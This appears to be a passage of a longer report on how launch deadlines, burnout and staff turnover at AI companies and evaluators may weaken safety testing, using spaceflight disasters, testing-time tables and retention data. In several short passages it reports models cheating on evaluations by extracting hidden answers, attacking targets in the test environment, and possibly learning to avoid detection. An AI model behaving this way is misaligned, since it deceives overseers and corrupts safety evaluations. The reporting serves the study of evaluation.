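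Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 independent samples covering 186,440 people. They divided working conditions into job demands, such as hazards and complexity, and job resources, such as knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment. They then tested two routes by which these conditions could affect safety:

1. Demands harm people's health and burn them out, and burnt-out people work less safely.
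2. Resources motivate people and engage them in their work, and engaged people work more safely.

The data supported both routes. Workers with more burnout tended to work less safely, and those who were more engaged tended to work more safely. Higher demands were also associated with lower engagement, and better resources with less burnout.

Two employees who work the same long hours may differ in how safely they work, depending on why they stay late. A red-teamer who stays until midnight because the problem is absorbing may notice more than usual, while a colleague who stays because the launch is on Thursday may stop reading the logs closely. Commitment to the mission could make someone more engaged, but it could also lead them to keep working when exhausted.

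Support at work may matter as much as the schedule. In every industry, a supportive environment explained more of the variation than any other resource, while the most important demand differed by industry. A company that won't move a launch date might still reduce burnout by giving its testers more help.

These correlations do not establish causation. Burnout may make people careless, but a serious accident can also burn people out, and a bad manager can cause both. Nahrgang and colleagues linked burnout to hazards and complexity, which are different kinds of strain from a short deadline. Feedback differs too, because a builder who skips a safety step may get hurt and learn from it, while an evaluator who overlooks a dangerous ability in a model may never find out. The findings make it plausible that strained staff at AI companies do worse safety work, but they can't show how much worse.

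### How schedules contributed to two shuttle disasters

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended postponing the launch because of the freezing weather. NASA's managers objected until Thiokol's managers approved the launch. The cold had stiffened the boosters' rubber O-ring seals, and hot exhaust escaped past them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died. The OECD's *Reflections on safety*, written by a former spacecraft engineer, says that NASA wanted a rapid launch schedule to justify its large investment in the shuttle.

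Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, wrote that NASA altered its safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that it could certify flights in time. A team that does this can complete every check and still become less safe, because the checks have become easier to pass. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, and NASA took the success of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Feynman argued that each case was a warning, because the O-rings were not designed to erode.

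In her 1996 study of the Challenger launch, which introduced the term normalization of deviance, Diane Vaughan argued that years of production pressure had gradually changed what engineers and managers considered an acceptable flaw, so the decision to launch seemed normal to the people who made it. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to save the schedule. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that some people in the many separate teams at NASA and its contractors did know about the risk. If Vaughan is right, a survey that asks AI staff whether a deadline has ever made them cut corners will miss much of the problem, because they no longer see what they are doing as cutting corners.

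NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to treat falling foam as a maintenance problem because it had happened on so many earlier flights. It also found that managers were under pressure to meet a fixed launch date, February 19, 2004, for a section of the International Space Station. After foam struck a booster in October 2002, NASA flew the next two missions, the second of them Columbia's, before engineers had finished studying the cause. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of its wing, but managers did not pursue the request.

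The Columbia deadline made people less curious about a result they already had, rather than shortening a test. An AI company could make the same mistake even with plenty of time for testing, if its staff were reluctant to find anything that would take longer to explain.

### How far the comparison with spaceflight goes

AI companies also approach a known release date with a safety judgement still to make, and earlier delays reduce the time for testing near the end of the schedule. Kroll and colleagues count a "permanent rush culture" among the hazards that AI development shares with industries that have had disasters. They also describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing argued that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, but it worked differently in the airliner,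 and pilots were not told about the differences. An AI company reasons similarly when it tests an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, and relies on the results to release a later one.

A shuttle launch became irreversible within seconds, while an AI company can limit or withdraw a model after release. Rushing is therefore less dangerous in AI, at least when someone notices a fault before it does lasting damage.

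Other differences make haste more dangerous in AI. NASA's engineers could recognise erosion of a seal as a departure from the design, which specified how the seal should behave, but nobody has a comparable specification for what happens inside a frontier model. When a test gives a strange result, staff first have to work out whether the model or the test is at fault, the sort of work people put off when time is short.

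Spaceflight also produced failures that people could count. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million by the managers'. AI companies have no such record for the worst outcomes they fear, so a manager's overconfidence can go uncorrected for longer.

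The long record of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme suggests that an organisation can keep a strict safety standard in place when people are in a hurry. The Navy set up the programme after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963, and it has lost no submarine that the programme certified. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, lacked certification because of schedule pressure, according to the OECD essay, though one sinking can't prove that certification would have saved the crew.

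### Burnout at AI companies and the UK institute

On September 22, 2026, the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had taken sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS, the newspaper's sources described burnout and low morale, which they blamed on tight schedules for testing unreleased models and alarm at how quickly AI was spreading and improving. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar complaints. One DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible task, and that many people were leaving or taking sick leave for their mental health.

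More time for testing would relieve only part of this strain, because some staff also worry about what the models can do and how others will use them. The DeepMind employee linked the strain to not knowing how others would use the technology, and mentioned the protests by Google staff in April over classified work for the US military. A former researcher at the institute said that specialists in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risks were especially shocked by what the newest models could do.

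A sense of mission may be another cause. A former employee of the institute told the Financial Times that believing you work on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of the same investigation. A mission may be both what Nahrgang and colleagues call a resource, which engages people, and what they call a demand, which wears them out.

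The institute sells no products and has no competitors, but the companies' launch dates still determine much of its schedule. Its staff may therefore feel the pressure of the race even though the institute takes no part in it. A change to OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal habits would affect them only if it also changed when those companies hand over their models.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and "several" is too vague to give a rate or support a comparison. The institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Judging whether its staff are unusually strained would require several years of sick leave figures from both the institute and a similar public body.

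Kommersant argues that a lack of time both worsens testing and burns out the testers, but it gives no figures for either effect. Its point about absent specialists still holds even if tired people make no extra mistakes. If two of an institute's four biology testers are on leave and the launch date stays the same, the other two must each do twice the work or test less.

### How long outside testers get

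The Financial Times' 2025 report on shorter testing at OpenAI also found that the company had promised to test for misuse by giving models extra training on dangerous material to see what they could do, but had done this only with older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised the findings and OpenAI's response.

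Companies seldom publish how long their own staff test a model, but they often say how long outside testers had. The last row of the table comes from the blog of the software company MindStudio, and the other rows come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen. Miclchen used an AI model to do the research and checked only some of it, so the figures are best read as approximate.

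| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
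| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | Roughly 3 days |

Pre-release testing periods of several months seem to have ended in 2024, but testing time has not fallen steadily since. METR had 6 days to test o1-preview and about three weeks to test GPT-5 a year later. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models shrank between November 2025 and February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that in September 2026 the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Because the institute had no access, rather than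 a short testing period, this is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was in a hurry.

Some of the figures measure different things. The GPT-4o period covers many red-teamers who tried successive versions, while the METR periods cover one organisation's work. Testers of the same model can also get different amounts of time. The Financial Times' sources said testers had only days for o3, but METR worked on it for at least two weeks.

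The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days of evaluation time as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Of the models in the table that were released after GPT-4o, only GPT-5 came close. METR received access four weeks (about 20 business days) before the model's release, although METR's evaluation took three weeks. If 20 business days is a reasonable minimum, most of these outside evaluations fell well short of it.

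### What a short test can and cannot find

A deadline most weakens the finding that a model seems safe, which a company needs before releasing it. A short test can prove that a fault exists. The UK institute's red team needed about six hours to break through the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. But if a team finds nothing in six hours, the fault may still be there. If testers had a 10% chance of finding a particular fault on each day they looked, they would have a 27% chance of finding it within three days and an 88% chance within 20.

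Evaluators with less time can also run fewer kinds of test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses through basic prompting and red-teaming. But they usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model use its full abilities, or rerun a test that failed for technical reasons. OpenAI's answer to complaints about short testing is automation, which speeds up existing tests but helps much less when a model has a new kind of fault and someone must first invent a test for it.

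OpenAI built a useful new safety test only after its models had attacked Hugging Face. It took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and added a target in the surrounding test equipment that a well-behaved model should leave alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on these targets 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI could have lacked this test earlier because staff had no time to build it or because nobody had thought of it. Only a lack of time would be evidence that deadlines make safety work worse.

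Longer access for outside evaluators can also delay a release and take up the time of company staff, who must supervise them. A model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators' findings no longer apply to the released version. Evaluators who start earlier would therefore still need time with the final version.

### Where companies and testers admit to a lack of time

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest recent case of a test not being run because it would have taken too long. Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first version of the model on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later, then released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments "would have taken a significant amount of time", according to the system card, as quoted by miclchen. This was better than a hasty all-clear, because readers of the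 card could see what was missing, but Anthropic still released the model without the assessment.

In other cases, companies and outside evaluators have acknowledged haste without linking it to a mistake. Anthropic said outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was arranged at "fairly short notice", with a "very rapid turnaround". METR wrote that it did its work on o3 in "only three weeks". In 2024, Anthropic decided to evaluate its models less often to avoid rushing, which is the closest a company has come to admitting that its own schedule threatened its tests.

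An error in the Astra system card shows how hard it is to trace a mistake to a deadline. OpenAI published the card on September 3, 2026, and revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days later because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. Someone in a hurry could easily make that mistake, but so could someone with plenty of time. OpenAI also revised the card's alignment section within a week of publication to explain more clearly what its tests could and could not establish. Readers who relied on the first version had less of that explanation on the day of the model's release.

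Most system cards also omit how long the company's staff had to consider the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, would have companies include this in every model report, and a report would need at least a rough figure to get full credit. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management. Reporting this time as well as the length of the tests is useful because people can have evidence and still not stop to consider it, as happened with the Columbia managers.

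### When time is not the main problem

METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left those attempts out, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

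Another week with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating and the same uncertainty. METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on. These take time to build, but evaluators can prepare them between launches. METR also wanted to know whether future models might learn to avoid detection. It said evaluators could not establish this through ordinary pre-release testing because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

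The science of evaluation also limits what safety tests can show. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

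Extra days may also come at the wrong stage. The UK institute tested GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly check the final configuration of its safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Evaluators are supposed to find a fault, wait for the company to repair it, and test again. If the company releases the model before the second test, its own word is the only assurance that the repair worked.

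### Which links have evidence behind them

David Robinson complains that OpenAI launches too often to take enough care. His argument depends on several causal steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers often get less time than the EU code recommends | Published access periods | Recorded for some launches |
| Short periods rule out some tests | Evaluators' accounts, and Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 | Shown in individual cases |
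| Tight schedules burn out testers | Anonymous sources at the UK institute | Reported, without figures |
| Burnt-out people work less safely | Nahrgang and colleagues | Measured in other industries, as a correlation |
| Rushed or tired AI staff miss more dangers | None that measures it directly | Assumed |

The evidence is strongest that short testing periods leave tests undone. This would happen even if evaluators were well rested, because they can't do three weeks of work in three days. A company that wants better safety work can therefore lengthen testing periods now, without waiting for research on how burnout affects its staff.

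### What a direct study would need to measure

No known study relates the hours people work at an AI company to the hazards they miss. Missed hazards are harder to measure than hours, because nobody knows about a fault that everybody overlooked. Researchers could solve this by planting faults, for example by training a model to misreport certain kinds of failure, and counting how many each group of testers finds.

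To find out whether short deadlines make testers miss faults, researchers should randomly assign testers a short or a long period with the same model. Comparing past launches would be a poor substitute because a company may spend longer on a model that already looks dangerous. Its longest tests could then find the most faults even if the extra time made no difference.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose testers with 20 days find 80% of the planted faults, and testers with three days find 60%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 80 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if several faults were in the same model, because a tester who finds one may know where to look for the others.

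To separate fatigue from lack of time, the researchers would also need each tester's hours over the previous weeks and separate measures of burnout and engagement. They could then compare a tired tester who has 20 days with a rested tester who has three. The testers should write down in advance what result would count as a failure. If they relax that standard as the deadline approaches, the researchers will be able to see the subtle change that Feynman described, which the testers might not notice.

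A fixed waiting period could provide evidence from real launches. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring companies from using a new checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after they file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to appear. If regulators lengthened the period for some companies before others, researchers could compare how many serious faults each group found before and after it began using its models.

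## Who stays, who leaves and what that does to a safety team

Longer testing periods help only if a company still employs people who want to use the extra time. A tester who would have asked for two more weeks may have moved to a rival, or stayed and stopped asking. Companies rarely publish how many of their safety staff leave, so most available figures cover whole workforces, or all researchers and engineers together.

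### How many people stay

The best-known retention rates come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that follows careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It calculated the share of new employees still at each company at the end of their second year. The rate was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire left out xAI because it had not operated for the whole period. The Meta figure covers all of Meta because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately.

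If people leave at a steady pace, two-year retention of 80% means about 11% leave each year, and 67% means about 18%. SignalFire (2026) put the share of engineers leaving large technology companies each year at about 9%. That figure includes engineers however long they have worked there, so the comparison is loose, but Anthropic's 2025 rate does not look extraordinary.

Anthropic's retention rate is also based on few people. It covers employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had only 85 staff at the start of 2023. In a group of 85, a two-point lead over DeepMind is fewer than two people. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. LinkedIn data can also overstate retention, because some people are slow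 to update their profiles after leaving. TechRepublic noted that two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta had not yet updated theirs.

SignalFire's 2026 report has no new retention rates for AI companies. More recent data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives Zeki's counts of how many people each company hired for every one who left.

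| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | No figure |
| xAI | Left out as too new | No figure | No figure |

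DeepMind's ratio has fallen a long way from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The closest figure to a retention rate for xAI covers only its founders, half of whom had left by February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed out the latest two, so this figure doesn't show how many wanted to leave.

### Why fast hiring distorts the figures

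The number of hires per leaver depends on how fast a company grows as well as how many people leave. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year. One grows by 10%, so it hires 20 people, or two per leaver. The other grows by 150%, so it hires 160 people, or 16 per leaver. By this measure, the second company looks eight times better at keeping staff, although both lost 10% of their researchers.

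Dividing a company's growth rate by its ratio minus one gives the number of leavers as a share of the workforce at the start of the year. This gives about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21% for OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These estimates are rough because they combine an average growth rate over several years with a ratio for 2025. Anthropic still loses a smaller share of its staff than OpenAI by this measure, as it does by SignalFire's rates.

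Estimates of the ratio of hires to departures differ. SignalFire estimated in *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them, far below the ratio of 22 that Zeki reported for Anthropic. SignalFire and Zeki counted different jobs over different periods. SignalFire also excluded new AI companies from its analysis of longer careers because they had too little history.

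Growth makes an old retention rate less relevant too. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least 82% of its staff had therefore worked there less than two years, and nobody can yet calculate how many of them will stay for two years. The 80% rate describes people who joined a small, little-known company before its shares had made anyone rich.

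### Mission, colleagues, access and pay

Amodei attributes Anthropic's retention to its mission. In 2025, when Meta was offering AI researchers enormous sums, he said on a podcast that several of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". TechRepublic also quoted Altman as saying that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Both men had an obvious interest in making these claims. Anthropic's staff could also have refused because they expected their shares to rise, so their staying doesn't show that the mission kept them. Anthropic was buying back shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion that year, and its listing in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion.

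Anthropic tries to distinguish job candidates who care about safety from those who want the money. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. Now that the question is public, it may mainly favor people who have prepared an answer, and Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching. A source told Axios for *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* that Amodei has worried about new staff coming for the money.

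Colleagues can be a reason to stay in a job or to leave it. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two others who had worked with him on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, soon followed. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that researchers who start their own companies often bring friends with them. One resignation could similarly lead to several more on a small safety team.

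Axios reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to choose their own technical approach. DeepMind has lost some of its appeal to them. It tightened its rules on publishing research, and a former engineer told Nolan that people who had expected to work in a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. A safety researcher who distrusts a company may stay because they would lose access to the models that worry them if they resigned.

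Pay is the easiest of these reasons to measure. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, but stock is the larger part of pay. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reported that stock made up about $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion the company spent on personnel in one quarter.

### Unvested shares and Anthropic's listing

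Technology companies usually grant shares that "vest", meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Someone who resigns normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest, although OpenAI's former non-disparagement agreements put even vested shares at risk. Anthropic's outstanding stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, and about $48 billion of that had not yet vested, according to figures in IBTimes UK.

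Before the listing, staff could sell their shares mainly when Anthropic arranged a sale. In 2025 it let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 a second sale let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell $4.66 billion of stock at $25.91 a share.

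Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their restricted shares from the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 annual results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows that staff and other holders could together sell up to 1.7 billion shares from the second full trading day after those results. Most employees will then have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before a plan takes effect, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The seven co-founders can't sell most of their stock for a year, Gulf News reported in *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

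The listing makes it easier for employees to leave with money, but it also raises the amount they give up if they leave before their options vest. An employee with 10,000 unvested options at Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.89 would have given up about $230,000 by resigning in April, based on the price in that month's sale, and about $801,000 by resigning on the day of the listing, based on the offer price. An employee whose options had all vested would lose nothing by leaving and could start to sell.

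IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* cites an estimate that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth more than $1 million, and about 600 hold more than $100 million. Andrew Benson told CNN that very few people had left and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving.

Wealth could affect safety work in opposite ways. A tester with several million dollars in the bank can risk annoying a manager, but one whose fortune is still in Anthropic shares may lose money if a long delay lowers the price. The release of the next 35% will be a rough test. If an unusual number of safety staff resign soon after they can sell, their shares were probably keeping some of them at the company.

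OpenAI is still private, so its staff cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. But current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the chance to own shares before the companies go public has helped OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from Google.

### Zookeepers and the sense of calling

Money explains much less in jobs that pay badly. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, studied American zookeepers, who earned $24,640 a year on average although about 82% had college degrees. The researchers formed hypotheses from interviews with 23 keepers at a zoo in the Midwest. They then tested these with a survey of 982 keepers, according to Knowt's *Study Notes on Neoclassical Calling and Zookeeping*, a summary of the paper. The survey covered 157 zoos.

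About nine in ten of the zookeepers interviewed expressed a strong sense of calling, the belief that they were meant to do this work. In the survey, keepers with a stronger calling found their work more meaningful and were more willing to sacrifice pay, time and comfort. They also felt a stronger moral duty towards the animals and held their zoo to a higher standard. Thompson said in *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* (BYU News) that such people feel "moral outrage" when they disagree with managers, and can become "a thorn in management's side".

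In the survey, keepers with a stronger calling also tended to earn less. Thompson suggested that managers might pay them less because they know these keepers won't quit. Low pay could also lead keepers to see their work as a calling, because the salary can't explain why they do it. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

In interviews, researchers asked zookeepers what would be "grounds for divorce from the zoo", and most said that nothing would make them leave. The researchers then asked what keepers would do if the zoo neglected or mistreated its animals. In a typical answer, quoted in *Do you have what it takes to find a professional calling?* (2011), a keeper still would not leave. Staying is therefore poor evidence that keepers approve of how the zoo is run, since an angry keeper may stay to protect the animals. A safety researcher who thinks a company is reckless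 could stay for a similar reason.

The keepers felt called to look after animals, whereas the research on misconduct for a company's sake was about people who identify with their employer. At a company like Anthropic, an employee whose calling is AI safety may judge the company severely when it falls short, while one who is devoted to the company itself may excuse it.

AI safety staff also have more choices than zookeepers. They are well paid and can do similar work at a rival company or an outside evaluator, while few keepers can do theirs outside a zoo. AI safety staff may therefore be more willing to leave, and the study can't show how often a sense of calling keeps them in their jobs.

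### What a retention rate leaves out

High retention preserves expertise. A tester who has worked on five launches remembers which faults earlier tests missed and whom to ask about a strange result. But retention can be high because people who once worried about the pace have got used to it.

A hypothetical safety team has 100 people, 40 of whom are worried about the pace of launches. Each year 30% of the worried staff and 10% of the others leave, and the company does not replace them. After one year, 28 worried and 54 other staff remain. After two years, about 20 and 49 remain, so the worried share has fallen from 40% to about 29%. The team's two-year retention rate is 68%, close to SignalFire's figure for the whole of OpenAI.

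The table compares this team with three others that start with the same people.

| What happens | Share of original staff still there | Worried share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried staff leave faster, over two years | 68% | 29% |
| Everyone leaves at the same rate, over two years | 68% | 40% |
| Nobody leaves, but 15% of worried staff stop worrying each year, over two years | 100% | 29% |
| Nobody leaves, but the team hires 150 people, 20% of them worried | 100% | 28% |

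Two of these teams have the same retention rate but very different shares of worried staff. Another keeps everyone, yet its share of worried staff falls as much as in the original example. The growing team's share falls by almost the same amount through hiring alone. A team growing at the rate Zeki found for Anthropic's research and engineering staff would add those 150 people in about a year. At that rate, the views of new recruits could matter more than the departure of a few well-known critics.

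The fall in the share of the team that is worried, from 40% to 29%, could affect decisions. If a company picks three team members at random to review a launch, the chance that none of them is worried rises from about 22% to about 36%. Worried people are not always right, and some of those who stopped worrying may have had good reason, such as better safeguards. But reviewers are less likely to test their assumptions if they all share them.

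Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on "what the majority thinks" and on people's incentives. When a doubter leaves, the remaining doubters become a smaller minority, so doubt may start to seem less reasonable even if the evidence has not changed and managers apply no pressure.

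### Safety departures since 2024

The table lists people who worked on safety or AI policy and whose departures became public. It is not a complete count.

| Date | Person and work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance research at OpenAI | Criticised the company publicly |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, joint heads of Superalignment at OpenAI | Sutskever founded a rival company, and Leike joined Anthropic to continue alignment research |
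| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | Joined Anthropic to work on alignment |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness at OpenAI | Turned to independent policy research |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, safeguards research at Anthropic | Planned to study poetry |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems at OpenAI | OpenAI put research and safety under one head |
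| August 2026 | Joe Benton, scalable oversight at Anthropic | Joined the evaluator METR |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, who had moved into safety research at Anthropic a week earlier | Called for governments or the whole industry to act |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, safety reports at OpenAI | Published his essay on its culture |

Zarkesh and Hitzig also left with public warnings, but neither worked on a safety team. OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, so her departure wasn't a resignation. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and Tech Brew noted that the dismissal followed her objections to a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The most prominent people to leave DeepMind in 2026, such as Jumper and the chief scientist Jeff Dean, were known mainly for research outside safety.

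These are very few people compared with the thousands the companies employ. Anthropic alone added more than 4,300 staff between the end of 2024 and September 2026. But a safety team can be small enough for a few departures to change it. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety, and only about 16 remained in August 2024. The roughly 14 who left were fewer than 2% of the 770 people OpenAI employed in late 2023, so the company's overall retention rate would barely have moved while this group lost nearly half its members. The group lost that share within months, whereas 13 of the 29 people who wrote DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper, a similar share, have left since it appeared in 2021, according to Nolan.

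The count comes from a critic who had already left, and it covers only people concerned with long-term risks, leaving out other staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", but he could not speak for everyone who left. Schulman, one of the 14, said he wanted to focus on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work.

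Leike and Schulman took their knowledge to a competitor, so the industry kept it. In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. If safety researchers follow the same pattern, Anthropic may become more careful while its rivals lose the people most likely to object to a launch. This could leave the world no safer, because a model from the least careful company can still do serious harm. Benton, by contrast, moved to METR, which can use what he knows to assess more than one company.

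People also move from safety into capabilities research. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI before leaving in 2024 to help found the start-up Thinking Machines. Axios reported in July 2026 that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Her return would count as a gain in OpenAI's retention rate, but she would not necessarily rejoin its safety team.

### Staying to influence decisions

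When Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI, he also made a case for staying. He told colleagues that the company needed employees who cared about its mission and would insist on rigorous decisions, because each launch sets a precedent for later ones. If the researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra had resigned a month earlier, their replacements might have missed the fault or thought it acceptable.

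At Anthropic, staying can also bring formal influence. Employees hold a special class of shares with votes on certain matters, and together with the founders they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Mowshowitz. These votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares employees pledge to charity. People who joined before May 17, 2024, can pledge up to half of their vested shares for a matching donation from the company, while later recruits can pledge only up to a quarter, Mint reported in *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Early employees also tend to own more shares, so they are likely to have much more say than the recruits who now make up most of the workforce.

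The argument for staying is weaker if managers know that a person will never leave. Thompson's explanation of zookeepers' pay applies here too, because a company has less reason to make concessions to a critic who will keep working whatever it decides. A researcher who would resign over a particular decision may have more influence, if managers believe the researcher would do it and would find them hard to replace. Managers are less likely to believe it of someone with a lot of unvested equity.

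It is also easy to keep postponing the decision to leave. Kokotajlo had begun to consider resigning from OpenAI before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, but he stayed for about five months after that. He thinks he probably made a positive difference at the company, but he told Goldman that he regretted not leaving sooner.

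## Can staff who disagree make themselves heard?

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed the kind of choice Kokotajlo faced, between staying at OpenAI and resigning, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, affects which they choose.

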